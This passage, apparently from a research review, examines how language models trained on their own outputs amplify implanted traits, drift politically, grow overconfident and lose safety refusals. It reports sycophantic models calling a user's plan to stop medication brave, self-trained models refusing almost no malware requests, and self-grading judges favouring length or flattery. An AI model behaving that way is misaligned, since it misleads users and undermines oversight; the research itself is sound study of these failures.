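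| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Lucky never amplified again, even with the original seed model. Sycophancy did so five times, all within ten repeats of a single configuration. Some weaker results were likely because the team chose these runs for having amplified, and a run picked for an extreme result tends to give a milder one when repeated.

Random chance, as in genetic drift, could account for much of this pattern. Suppose 40% of a seed model's answers show a trait, and each later model shows it at exactly the rate found in 40 answers from the model before. In roughly a quarter of runs, the trait would then be at least 15 percentage points above its starting rate in at least one of generations four to six. The observed total, 43 of 170, is also about a quarter. With 1,000 answers per generation, chance would almost never produce a rise of that size. The comparison is loose because the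 judge rates how strongly an answer shows the trait and the runs started from different scores, but drift fits both the erratic results of small runs and the steady results of large ones.

Hopelessness rose in two thirds of the restarted repeats, which drift does not explain, so something about those seed models must have pushed the score up. The generated text suggests that it was repetition. The Llama model fell into loops of "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and the Qwen model repeated single tokens or echoed the prompt. Repeated text tends to make further repetition more likely, so the repetition may have amplified itself, and the judge then scored it as despair.

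The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Many retrained seed models never acquired the trait because, as Roe and colleagues explain, two more or two fewer examples could determine whether hopelessness or sycophancy took hold at all. Those runs show how hard it was to implant a trait with so few examples, but they provide little evidence about what would have happened to it afterwards.

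### Copying documents

To imitate pretraining on web text, the team ran a similar loop with free-form documents. Each model continued a neutral opening, such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and a fresh copy of the initial model then trained on the resulting documents. These runs tested bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Traits amplified in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for NVIDIA pessimism. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per generation but held steady or decayed with 50. In a few of these cases, the trait still amplified after the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so the effect was somewhat more robust than in the SFT cases.

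The judge based the NVIDIA score on general cautiousness, because the team thought bearishness about one company was too narrow to survive many generations. The questions were about things like buying a house or planning a road trip. A higher score could therefore mean that the model hedges more about everything.

Almost every loop so far restarted from the initial model. Carrying the weights forward instead made little difference to hopelessness, as the table shows. Continued document training on Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced no significant amplification either. Carrying the weights forward is therefore not enough by itself to make a trait grow.

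### Why the preference loop compounds

The loop that did reliably amplify traits used DPO. Roe and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the initial model had written the rejected one. In each later generation, the newest model wrote the chosen responses, the initial model still wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the newest weights. The researchers selected these responses by which model had written them, without comparing their quality.

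The lucky and bliss traits started near the initial model's level and grew, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. In the main lucky experiment, the trait grew in every setting with 80 or more pairs per generation, across a sixteenfold range of β. When each generation restarted from the initial model, lucky and misanthropy stayed close to that model's level. Scores rose in only one restarted setting, which combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs, and they stopped rising after the second generation.

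A simplified calculation shows why the two versions behave differently. Suppose a response either has the trait or lacks it, and let *L*<sub>*j*</sub> be the log-odds of the trait in generation *j*, with *L*<sub>0</sub> for the initial model. DPO shifts the log-odds from those of the reference model by *k* times the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Training to the exact optimum would give *k* = 1/β, and stopping early gives a smaller *k*.

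In the continued loop, the previous model is the reference and also writes the chosen responses, so

*L*<sub>*j*</sub> = *L*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + *k*(*L*<sub>*j*−1</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub>).

Each generation multiplies the distance from the initial model by 1 + *k*, which is always more than 1. In the restarted loop the initial model is the reference, so

*L*<sub>*j*</sub> = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *k*(*L*<sub>*j*−1</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub>),

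and each generation multiplies the distance by *k* alone. If the initial model shows a trait in 10% of responses, the seed model in 15%, and *k* is 0.5, the continued loop reaches 79% after five more generations. The restarted loop is back at 10%.

To limit this growth, Roe and colleagues recommend capping how many rounds of DPO build on one another. By this calculation, restarting prevents growth only if each round of training is mild enough to keep *k* below 1. The experiments used β values from 0.025 to 0.4, so training to the optimum would have given a *k* of at least 2.5. The restarted runs presumably stayed flat because one pass over 40 to 160 pairs stops far short of the optimum. The one restarted setting where the trait rose used stronger training, which fits this explanation, although raising the learning rate much further mostly made the models incoherent.

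The lucky trait still grew reliably when the rejected responses came from the model two generations back. In the same simplified terms, each step is then *k* times the previous one, so a trait keeps moving in whatever direction it last moved.

This experiment demonstrates selection, in the sense used in the previous section, but its design fixes the direction of selection in advance by building in a constant preference for newer output. Roe and colleagues mean this preference to represent users who come to favour whatever the latest model does, and a developer who keeps retraining on their choices. The design is a fair model of that situation, but it provides much less evidence about the more usual arrangement, in which a grader chooses between two responses from the same model and a trait gains only if the grader tends to prefer it.

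Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could naturally grow this way, since users may favour agreement, but they report no DPO runs with sycophancy. The DPO evidence also comes from a single model with 4 billion parameters. They suggest that amplification requires continual learning, which is a slightly stronger claim than their results support. Hopelessness grew repeatedly in restarted SFT, and continued training on documents amplified nothing. In the cases where traits grew reliably, training constantly pushed in one direction and the weights carried the effect forward.

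The scores come from only 12 questions, so noise could hide slow growth, but it can hardly explain a climb to the top of the scale. The small sample of questions therefore casts more doubt on the finding that traits persist than on the finding that they grow under DPO.

The datasets were tiny by industrial standards. Larger ones would reduce drift but would not weaken a consistent preference. The choice of prompts probably made growth easier to find. Roe and colleagues observed that open-ended requests for advice gave traits more opportunity to appear than other prompts would, yet even with these requests, amplification was rare in SFT.

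### Growth at the expense of coherence

A model can score high on a trait while its writing loses coherence. One lucky SFT run ended near the maximum score with answers that were mostly repeated emojis. A misalignment run on documents declined into short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice a model that no longer writes sentences.

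Besides the judge's coherence scores, the researchers tracked sentence length, the share of characters that were emojis, and perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and is calculated from the average log-probability of the text's tokens. Degenerate, repetitive text can score better than normal text on this measure, because a phrase that has already appeared five times is easy to predict a sixth time. The researchers therefore also computed perplexity on short blocks without the text that came before them.

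The same problem arose when Holistic AI trained GPT-2 on news articles the model had generated. Perplexity fell over the generations, which would normally indicate better text, but the articles lost focus and were largely incoherent by the tenth generation.

The DPO models degraded less. Their coherence scores mostly stayed high, although in the bliss example average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth generation. Roe and colleagues also estimated the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In the lucky runs it rose along with the trait, so the models were not just repeating one stock answer. In three runs with many pairs and a low β, the branching factor dropped sharply and coherence fell too.

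The deterrent is weakest when a trait is compatible with fluent writing. In the SFT runs where sycophancy grew, answers turned into formulaic praise but remained readable, so a check for broken text would pass them. When users wrote that they had stopped taking medication or wanted essential oils instead of surgery, the models called these plans brave or inspiring and never advised against them.

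### Tendencies that nobody implanted

Implanted traits allow clean experiments, but developers worry at least as much about leanings a model already has. The best-known case of such a leaning growing is the earlier GPT-2 work, in which researchers at Holistic AI fine-tuned the model on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of each article by continuing it in blocks of 64 tokens, and the researchers trained the next generation on those versions. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of the output.

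Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, the share was 53.7%. Self-training then raised it to a peak of 67.6% at the sixth generation, after which it levelled off. About 7 points of the 21-point rise came from training on human-written text, before self-training began. In one example, an article about "undocumented immigrants" became one about "illegal immigrants", and by the fourth generation it praised Donald Trump as a man of action.

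The models' deterministic text generation probably contributed. This usually means always selecting the most probable next token, which is the most extreme version of the sharpening described in the previous section.

The labels also became less reliable as the text degraded. The classifier was trained on real journalism, but the first synthetic version of the immigration article already repeated whole sentences several times. The classifier gave that version a 99.6% probability of being centrist, while the researchers judged its emphasis to be closer to the right.

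Human text kept the skew down in this main experiment. When the team mixed 10% of the real articles into each round, or kept all earlier data, the right-leaning share at the tenth generation was about 42%, lower than in untouched GPT-2. The clearest growth without collapse came from a second experiment, which began with only centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% while text quality held up, even though the researchers preserved some real articles. Those articles were also centrist, so they reinforced the leaning, which a more balanced set might have corrected.

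According to Holistic AI, the published version adds simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, which supports treating amplification and collapse as separate processes. The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons in the layers studied, 3,243 had weights that correlated with political bias and 1,033 had weights that correlated with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. However, correlations of this kind cannot establish what causes changes in political bias or text quality.

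A model's style can shift as well as its opinions. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 linguistic features through ten rounds of continued training in five models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia (2.8 billion). Each round used 3,000 texts. Liu ranked the features by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations a sentence needs to contain the feature. A connective such as "moreover" has depth zero, and a passive has depth two.

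When GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own output, connectives more than doubled in frequency, hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%, and em-dashes rose by 29%. Questions fell by 92%, and parentheses, passives and subjunctives each fell by more than half. Training GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of rounds did not produce this pattern, so additional training alone did not cause it.

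The growth of surface markers was more consistent across models than the loss of complex syntax. In the largest model, depth-zero features grew by an average of 345%, while those at depth two fell by only 3%. The rank correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.54 in the pooled data from all five models. For GPT-2 alone it was 0.37, which is not statistically significant with 17 features.

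Exclamation marks are an exception, since they have depth zero but nearly vanished from GPT-2's output. Liu suggests that they started out too rare for the loop to amplify, at 1.03 per thousand tokens in sampled text. But hedges started at 1.16 and grew, so this explanation works only if the threshold for growth falls between those two rates. The prompts were all openings of declarative sentences, which may have suppressed exclamations and questions regardless of depth.

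In Liu's study, whether traits grew depended on the sampling method. When Liu sampled from GPT-2's full distribution, with no temperature adjustment or cut-off, depth-zero features declined by about 11% over five generations. When the sampling was more restrictive than in the main runs, nearly every feature declined. Connectives and hedges grew only under an intermediate setting, which also penalised repeated words. That penalty may have encouraged some of the variety, since the share of distinct words also rose. A developer could therefore mistake an effect of the sampling settings for a general tendency of self-training.

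Liu continued training from the previous generation's weights, so the changes could have built up in the weights as well as in the text. Guo and colleagues restarted training every generation to separate these two effects. They also found that rare constructions declined, so the text alone can cause that part of the loss.

### Safety behaviour missing from the data

A loop can also change behaviour that never appears in its training text. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that models that had improved themselves on tasks of their own making had become less safe. They call such unintended change "misevolution".

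Shao and colleagues mainly studied Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, solves them, and receives rewards based on the results of running the code. They gave four Qwen2.5 models four safety tests before and after this training. Three of the tests measure the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers safely. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, measures the percentage of 160 requests for malicious software that the model refuses.

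| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every comparison moved in the same direction. Some of the drops are small. The 7B base model's 4.5-point drop on HarmBench, for example, amounts to 18 of 400 requests. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation there. The most striking change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one.

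Meanwhile, the training improved the same coder model's math skills, as intended. Its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models. They tested safety every ten steps and found that it tended to decline gradually.

SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, showed a related loss of safety after practising on tasks that a companion model made progressively harder. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before this self-training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to keep out bots. In one case, SEAgent refused before the training to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but began the task afterwards.

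If the trait is "complies with harmful requests", these scores meet a purely numerical definition of amplification, because the trained models comply more than the models they started from. But the cause looks more like forgetting. Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions from Absolute Zero and found ordinary coding tasks and nothing overtly harmful, so new versions did not have a growing number of unsafe answers to copy. The model did as it was asked thousands of times in the data, and it seems there were hardly any requests it should have refused. That would also explain why refusals fell most steeply for requests to write code.

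In an additional experiment with a similar result, the researchers used the correct solutions from self-play for plain SFT on the original 7B coder model. After this single round of imitation, the model's safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the full reinforcement learning loop.

Shao and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure may be the main cause, and they connect their result to earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that pressure, because the two methods differ in how they use the data as well as in how strongly they change the model. It also doesn't show that self-generated data are worse than other data. Testing that would require training the same model on a similar amount of human-written code.

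Shao and colleagues partly restored the safety of the self-trained 7B base model by briefly training it with DPO on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety. Its safe rate on HarmBench had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5% during self-training, and DPO raised it to 62.75%, regaining 13 of the 18 safe answers lost. The pairs came from an outside dataset, and a developer who wanted the loop to run unattended would have to supply such data again whenever safety declined.

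The experiments with implanted traits could have missed this kind of forgetting, because Roe and colleagues scored each model only on the trait they had given it and the quality of its writing. Both scores could have held steady while the model became less likely to refuse requests.

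## Does self-training make a model overconfident?

Most assistant models are already overconfident, so researchers don't need to implant the trait to study it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that pretrained models usually give their answers probabilities that roughly match their accuracy, and that post-training makes them overconfident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found the same in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. A self-training loop therefore usually starts from an overconfident model, and the open question is whether further rounds make the model more overconfident.

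Older work on image classifiers suggests that self-training might make a model overconfident. In pseudo-labelling, a model treats its own predictions as correct labels and trains on them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that a model trained with a simple version of this method overfits to the wrong labels, which is called confirmation bias.

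### Measuring confidence

A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. If it makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct, to use the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

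ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (|*B*<sub>*m*</sub>|/*n*) × |acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>)|

Here *n* is the number of answers, |*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
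| 0.75 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10. This figure does not show the direction of the errors. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one. Its average confidence is 0.77 and its accuracy is 0.71, so it is overconfident by only 0.06 overall. A rise in ECE can therefore come from growing underconfidence. ECE is also biased upward in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 300 questions, spread evenly over ten bins, would still have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance.

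Often a model is too confident in all its answers, and the developer can correct this by applying a single temperature to its probabilities, as in sampling. At a temperature of 2, a 90% to 10% split between two options becomes 75% to 25%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature always makes a classifier less certain and never changes which option it ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. Developers normally choose the temperature using questions with known answers.

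Rescaling improves discrimination, the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones, much less. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Changing the temperature doesn't affect the ranking when each question has two options. With more options, it can reorder some answers, but it adds no information about which are right.

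### Models that revise their answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond Accuracy* that repeated self-improvement makes models increasingly overconfident. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. In most of their experiments, the model answered a question, then spent several rounds writing feedback on its answer and using that feedback to revise it. In some, it also wrote out its reasoning first. Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, tended to rise over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first.

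These experiments bear only partly on self-training, because revising an answer in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Falling accuracy may also explain part of the rise in ECE, since Llama became less accurate as it revised its answers, and that raises calibration error even if confidence doesn't change. Huang and colleagues did fine-tune both models in one set of experiments, but they used an existing self-correction dataset from other researchers, not answers the models had just written. Fine-tuning improved Llama's calibration and worsened the DeepSeek model's.

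Revision does not always hurt calibration. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), models became more certain as they revised their answers, but their calibration error fell and then levelled off.

Huang and colleagues also compared three recalibration schedules: once before the first round, after every round, and once at the end. In their abstract, they recommend recalibrating after every round, but in their results section and conclusion they favour a single recalibration at the end, which produced the lowest ECE. For Llama, the other two schedules led to a higher ECE than no recalibration. This is probably because each revision shifts the model's confidence again, so an earlier correction no longer fits.

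### Five rounds of plain self-training

Sumit and colleagues tested the effect of training itself. They asked Qwen3-1.7B 3,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned it on its own short answers, without checking whether they were right. They did this for five rounds, each starting from the previous round's weights. After each round, the model answered the same 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, none of which were in the training pool. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the option letters, after correcting for any general preference for particular letters.

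Before self-training, the model was already so overconfident that any increase would have been hard to see. It got 57.3% of the questions right with an average confidence of 96.3%, and on nearly half of them its confidence was at least 99.9999%. Over five rounds of self-training, its raw expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.015 from 0.391.

The researchers therefore first calibrated the starting model by fitting a temperature on half of the questions. They applied the same temperature to the fifth-round model and compared its confidence with its accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. By this measure, the standard loop produced modest amplification, leaving the model overconfident by 0.049, or about five percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across three random seeds.

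The model kept most of what it knew. Accuracy went from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. The ranking of answers by confidence worsened mainly at the top, where accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions fell from 0.867 to 0.800. Wrong answers among those 120 questions rose from about 16 to 24. A user who trusted only the model's most confident answers would therefore see about 50% more errors, although a standard accuracy benchmark would show almost no change.

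### Why confidence rose

Sumit and colleagues traced the rise to two features of their loop, which trained twice on a single answer to each question and used top-*p* sampling with a threshold of 0.95. Whenever the most likely next token had a probability of at least 0.95, the sampler always chose it, so the alternatives never reached the training data. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds. As the model becomes more confident, the cut-off removes more alternatives, which makes the model more confident still.

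To separate these causes, the researchers tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In the standard loop, entropy on the model's own answers fell by 60% over four rounds.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-*p* sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Half of the answers, two passes, top-*p* sampling | 88.1% |
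| One pass, top-*p* sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

The last row comes from a single seed. The row with half of the answers is a control with as many training steps as one pass over all of them. The model lost more entropy in the control than in the single pass, so repeating answers reduces entropy even when the number of steps is the same. It lost much less in the control than in the standard loop, so more than half of the benefit of a single pass came from training less.

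Although its entropy stayed flat, the model trained with one pass over exact samples ended up underconfident by 0.073 on the multiple-choice questions. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already expects makes it more confident, while shifting the emphasis to tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. Removing the causes of sharpening can therefore leave the second effect stronger than the first.

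### What the remedies fix

The team then changed one element of the loop at a time. Several of the changes came from research on model collapse, where researchers try to preserve diversity and knowledge. Few had checked how these changes affect a model's confidence.

In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed that a fine-tuned Llama model gave higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in unseen text. They therefore used truncated cross-entropy, a loss function that ignores any token to which the model already gives more than a set probability, such as 0.9, and treats the rest as usual. They report that models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

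The focal loss is a similar but gentler method that multiplies each token's loss by (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *p* is the token's probability and γ sets the strength. If γ is 2, a token with a probability of 0.5 keeps a quarter of its weight and one with a probability of 0.9 keeps a hundredth. An entropy bonus works more directly, by rewarding the model for spreading out its predictions.

The table shows the results after five rounds, averaged over three seeds. Positive numbers in the second column mean overconfidence and negative ones mean underconfidence. The second-to-last column gives the ECE with the temperature fitted at the start, and the last column gives it with a temperature reset each round without labels.

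| Training method | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy on surest fifth | ECE, original temperature | ECE, reset temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
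| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus all kept overall confidence close to its calibrated starting level, but none raised AUROC by a statistically significant amount. Focal loss and using two samples per question did raise AUROC, but they left the model underconfident. The gain from focal loss may come partly from weaker training, since its AUROC was not significantly higher than the control's, which used half of the answers.

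Adding reference answers, the standard defence against collapse, overcorrected confidence the most. Replacing half of the model's answers with the datasets' own answers lowered raw ECE by 0.072, but when measured from a calibrated start, the same model was underconfident by 19 percentage points. Raw ECE improves when an overconfident model becomes less confident, whether or not its confidence becomes more informative.

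The researchers also tried selecting data by confidence, keeping the half of each round's answers that the model was surest of. The resulting model was overconfident by 0.046, whereas a model trained on a random half was underconfident by only 0.003. Selecting by confidence cancelled the benefit of training on less data. The increase in overconfidence makes sense because training on the surest answers sharpens a model most, but the test used one seed and one selection rule.

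### Recalibrating without labels

Because most of the change was in overall confidence, Sumit and colleagues could largely undo it after training. In each round, they chose the temperature at which the model's average uncertainty on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model, which doesn't require knowing the answers. In every setup except label smoothing, which they tried with one seed, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of what they got by refitting the temperature on correct answers.

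Combining this step with the focal loss gave the best overall result. ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.094, about the same as the standard loop, and AUROC after rescaling was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. The ECE differences among the better methods are too small to rank them, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of around 0.06 on samples of this size.

The method still uses some labels, because the researchers calibrated the starting model with correct answers. It also assumes that the model should be as uncertain in round five as it was at the start, which was reasonable here because accuracy barely changed. If self-training made the model much more accurate, keeping its uncertainty at the starting level would make it underconfident.

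Luo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they matched the confidence of post-trained models to that of their pretrained versions. Where the two versions chose different answers, the pretrained model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether the post-trained model was right, and matching it made the post-trained model underconfident. They therefore used only questions that both versions answered the same way. For Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced average ECE on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from a temperature fitted with labels. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses the pretrained model's confidence, and its results on MMLU and TriviaQA were comparable to labelled temperature scaling.

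Most of the evidence on remedies comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Sumit and colleagues repeated only the standard loop and the reset temperature on Qwen3-8B, where resetting again worked about as well as refitting on labels. They trained on short open-ended answers but measured confidence only on multiple-choice questions, so a model's certainty in ordinary prose could behave differently. They also ran only three seeds per method, which is few for effects this small, and did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They drew the distinction between overall confidence and ranking from the data, and only one of three seeds supported their original hypothesis that calibration worsens before accuracy does.

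### Loops that also make the model better

Real pipelines usually include a signal that improves the model, such as a check on the final answer. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in such a pipeline. They trained six models on the MATH dataset of competition problems for three rounds of STaR, which keeps only solutions that reach the correct answer. To measure confidence, they asked each model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

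| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.525 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.544 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.408 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.676 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.727 | 0.710 |

These figures give little support to Yeom and colleagues' claim that overconfidence is a substantial drawback of this kind of training. ECE rose sharply in only one model, Qwen3-4B, and the same model's ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. After STaR, Qwen3-1.7B solved 79% of the GSM8K problems and had an ECE of 0.541. At that accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 0.21 of the ECE, even if the model were certain of every answer, so most of the error must have been underconfidence.

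Their remedy was to train the model to judge its own right and wrong answers as well as to solve problems. On MATH, this gave a lower ECE than plain STaR in four of the six models. The two smallest became worse calibrated.

The pattern was different in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model given extra information, such as a worked solution. That information justifies the teacher's confidence, but the student learns to express the same confidence without it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested two such methods on two models and two kinds of task. Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, in one case to an average of 99.6%. But overconfidence, strictly defined as the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell in all eight because accuracy rose more.

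Self-training can weaken a model's ability to signal doubt. For Qwen3-8B on tool-use tasks, the share of pairs in which a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085 under one method. This measure counts ties as failures, and a model that almost always reports near-total certainty produces many ties. The measure rose for Olmo-3-7B on the same tasks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence statements in the training text with the student model's actual success rate over several attempts, Qwen3-8B's average overconfidence on tool use fell from 32 percentage points to slightly below zero, with no loss of accuracy.

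Training a model on its own judgements can even improve its calibration. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) starts from the observation that models judge an answer more reliably when asked whether it is true than when asked to state their confidence in it. Training four small models on these true-or-false judgements, without any labels, reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78%.

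## What happens when the model also grades itself?

When a model grades its own answers, either by scoring them or by taking a vote among them, its grading preferences determine what it learns. A small bias in the grading can therefore affect every later round of training.

### A model that marks its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the version with marks. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of answering requests and 1,630 examples of scoring an answer out of 5. The resulting model could do both jobs, and each round of the loop then had five steps:

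1. A fixed model writes new prompts, with a few existing ones as examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The current model scores every answer three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. The researchers train the current model on these pairs with DPO, which gives the next model.

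This loop ran twice, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. GPT-4 then compared the models on 256 test prompts. The second model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

The models also became slightly better at judging, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%, although their training included no further examples of scoring. Yuan and colleagues call this "a kind of virtuous circle". But people wrote the answers in that test, so it could not show whether the models were increasingly overrating answers that shared their own habits.

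The quality of the scores also depends heavily on the grading prompt. Before any training on scoring examples, the model's scores matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with a prompt that awarded points for separate qualities, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt.

### Longer answers in every round

On AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests, the first model's answers averaged 1,092 characters, the second's 1,552 and the third's 2,552. Length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, but the second round also used nearly twice as many training pairs, so the judge's preference for length may not have become stronger.

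A constant preference for longer answers is enough to cause this growth, because each round starts from the longer answers the model learned in the last one, and the judge again tends to pick the longest. The growth stops only if the preference fades, for example because every answer earns full marks and no pairs remain to train on. Ren and colleagues' DPO runs produced similar growth with a separate model as the judge, so self-grading isn't necessary.

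Length may also explain some of the apparent improvement. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it could have influenced GPT-4's verdicts. Later models also did better in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, but people tend to prefer longer answers too.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured this bias directly and removed most of it. Their loop doesn't ask the model for marks. Instead, it uses the fact that after a round of DPO, the trained model π and its reference copy π<sub>ref</sub> together define a reward for any answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

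*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)).

An answer scores well if the earlier preference training made it more probable. When the researchers ranked the model's new answers this way, the chosen ones were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They therefore subtracted α|*y*| from the reward, where |*y*| is the answer's length in characters, and searched for the α that brought the average length gap closest to zero. At α = 0.023, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

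Each round also included some of the original preference data. Together, these changes raised the win rates of two models by 8.02 and 9.35 percentage points on a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length, so the benefit of self-grading doesn't come from length alone. Other traits would be harder to penalize than length, which is easy to measure. A penalty for flattery requires a reliable measure of flattery, and a model that favors flattering answers when grading is unlikely to provide one.

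### Do models overrate their own writing?

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) studied self-grading without training. Models translated sentences, then criticised and revised their translations for ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher. No weights changed, so any growth in bias came from the grading and revising.

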